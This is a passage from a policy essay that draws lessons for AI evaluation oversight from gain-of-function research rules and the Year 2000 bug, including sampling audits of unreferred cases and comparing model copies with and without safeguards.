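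A disputed grant shows how both filters could matter. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. NIH decided that the experiments fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people. As a further precaution, it required EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. But the work never went to the committee, and the backup trigger relied on the researchers to report their own result.

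The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease, and gave scientists and their institutions initial responsibility for identifying relevant work. The day before it was to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to pause funding for dangerous research of this kind. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some that critics considered harmless. The number of projects caught rose from three to dozens mainly because officials used a different definition and applied it more aggressively.

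An auditor can measure this error by checking a random sample of the cases that nobody referred. Suppose an agency considers 500 risky-sounding proposals and refers 3 to a committee. Independent experts read 100 of the other 497 and find 2 that should have been referred. The agency therefore probably missed about 10 of the 497, which means it caught only 3 out of 13, or 23%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 2 errors, but it is far more informative than the 3 referrals. AI companies could let outsiders check a random sample of the internal models, updates and specialized versions that the companies decided did not need a full evaluation.

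Scientists describe an experiment before they do it, so a committee can block one that would create a dangerous pathogen. But AI developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and mostly find out by training and testing it. An audit of skipped evaluations might therefore reveal that staff had been using a dangerous model for months.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. Many programs would therefore read 2000 as 1900, and might miscalculate interest, reject valid payments or shut down. Organizations spent years listing their systems, repairing or replacing programs, and testing them with the clock set forward. Gartner, a research company, estimated the work would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

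Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Monitoring equipment failed at a few Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone, and the United States temporarily lost information from some spy satellites. Many people concluded that the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug had been wasted. The best evidence for this view was a comparison by the Australian economist John Quiggin, who argued that countries such as Italy and Russia, along with many small businesses and schools, had done far less than Australia or the United States and had suffered no more. If the danger had been as great as consultants claimed, the unprepared should have had visible problems.

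Engineers who had worked on the problem replied that the comparison was unfair. Countries that spent little generally relied less on computers and could more easily do things by hand. They also benefited from other people's repairs, because a software company that fixed a program for an American bank usually sold the same version abroad. Countries that started late could copy solutions and concentrate on their most important systems.

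The comparison can therefore greatly understate the value of the repairs. Suppose a prepared country has 1,000 computer systems per 10,000 people. Without repairs 20 would fail, but with them only 2 do, so the repairs prevent 18 failures. An unprepared country has 500 systems per 10,000 people and gets 80% of the benefit through imported software. Its failure rate is 5.6 per 1,000 systems, so it has 2.8 failures. Someone comparing 2 failures with 2.8 would think the repairs prevented only 0.8 failures rather than 18.

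This doesn't justify all of the spending. If software companies' repairs protected even the countries that did little else, some of the local inspections and consultants in richer countries may have been unnecessary. Quiggin's evidence is more persuasive against this extra spending than against the whole budget.

Counting visible failures on the first day also missed less obvious ones. In January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. It gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and nobody noticed until May. Four women who had been told their risk was low had babies with the condition.

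The most convincing evidence that Y2K repairs were needed came from running an unrepaired copy of a program with its clock set to 2000. If it miscalculated interest and the repaired copy did not, the bank knew the repair had prevented that error, whatever happened in other countries. AI developers can run the same attack on two copies of a model, one with its safeguards and one without, and publish the difference. Anthropic did something similar when it checked which of its newer filters would have stopped its three hacking incidents. If the unprotected copy gives an attacker no useful help either, the safeguard may be unnecessary for that model, and critics of its cost would have a good argument.

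Programmers fixing the Year 2000 bug had a much easier problem in one respect, because they knew years in advance exactly when their repairs had to work. It can be unclear whether an AI safety threshold has been crossed, and METR and Anthropic disagreed in 2026 about how likely it was that one already had been.
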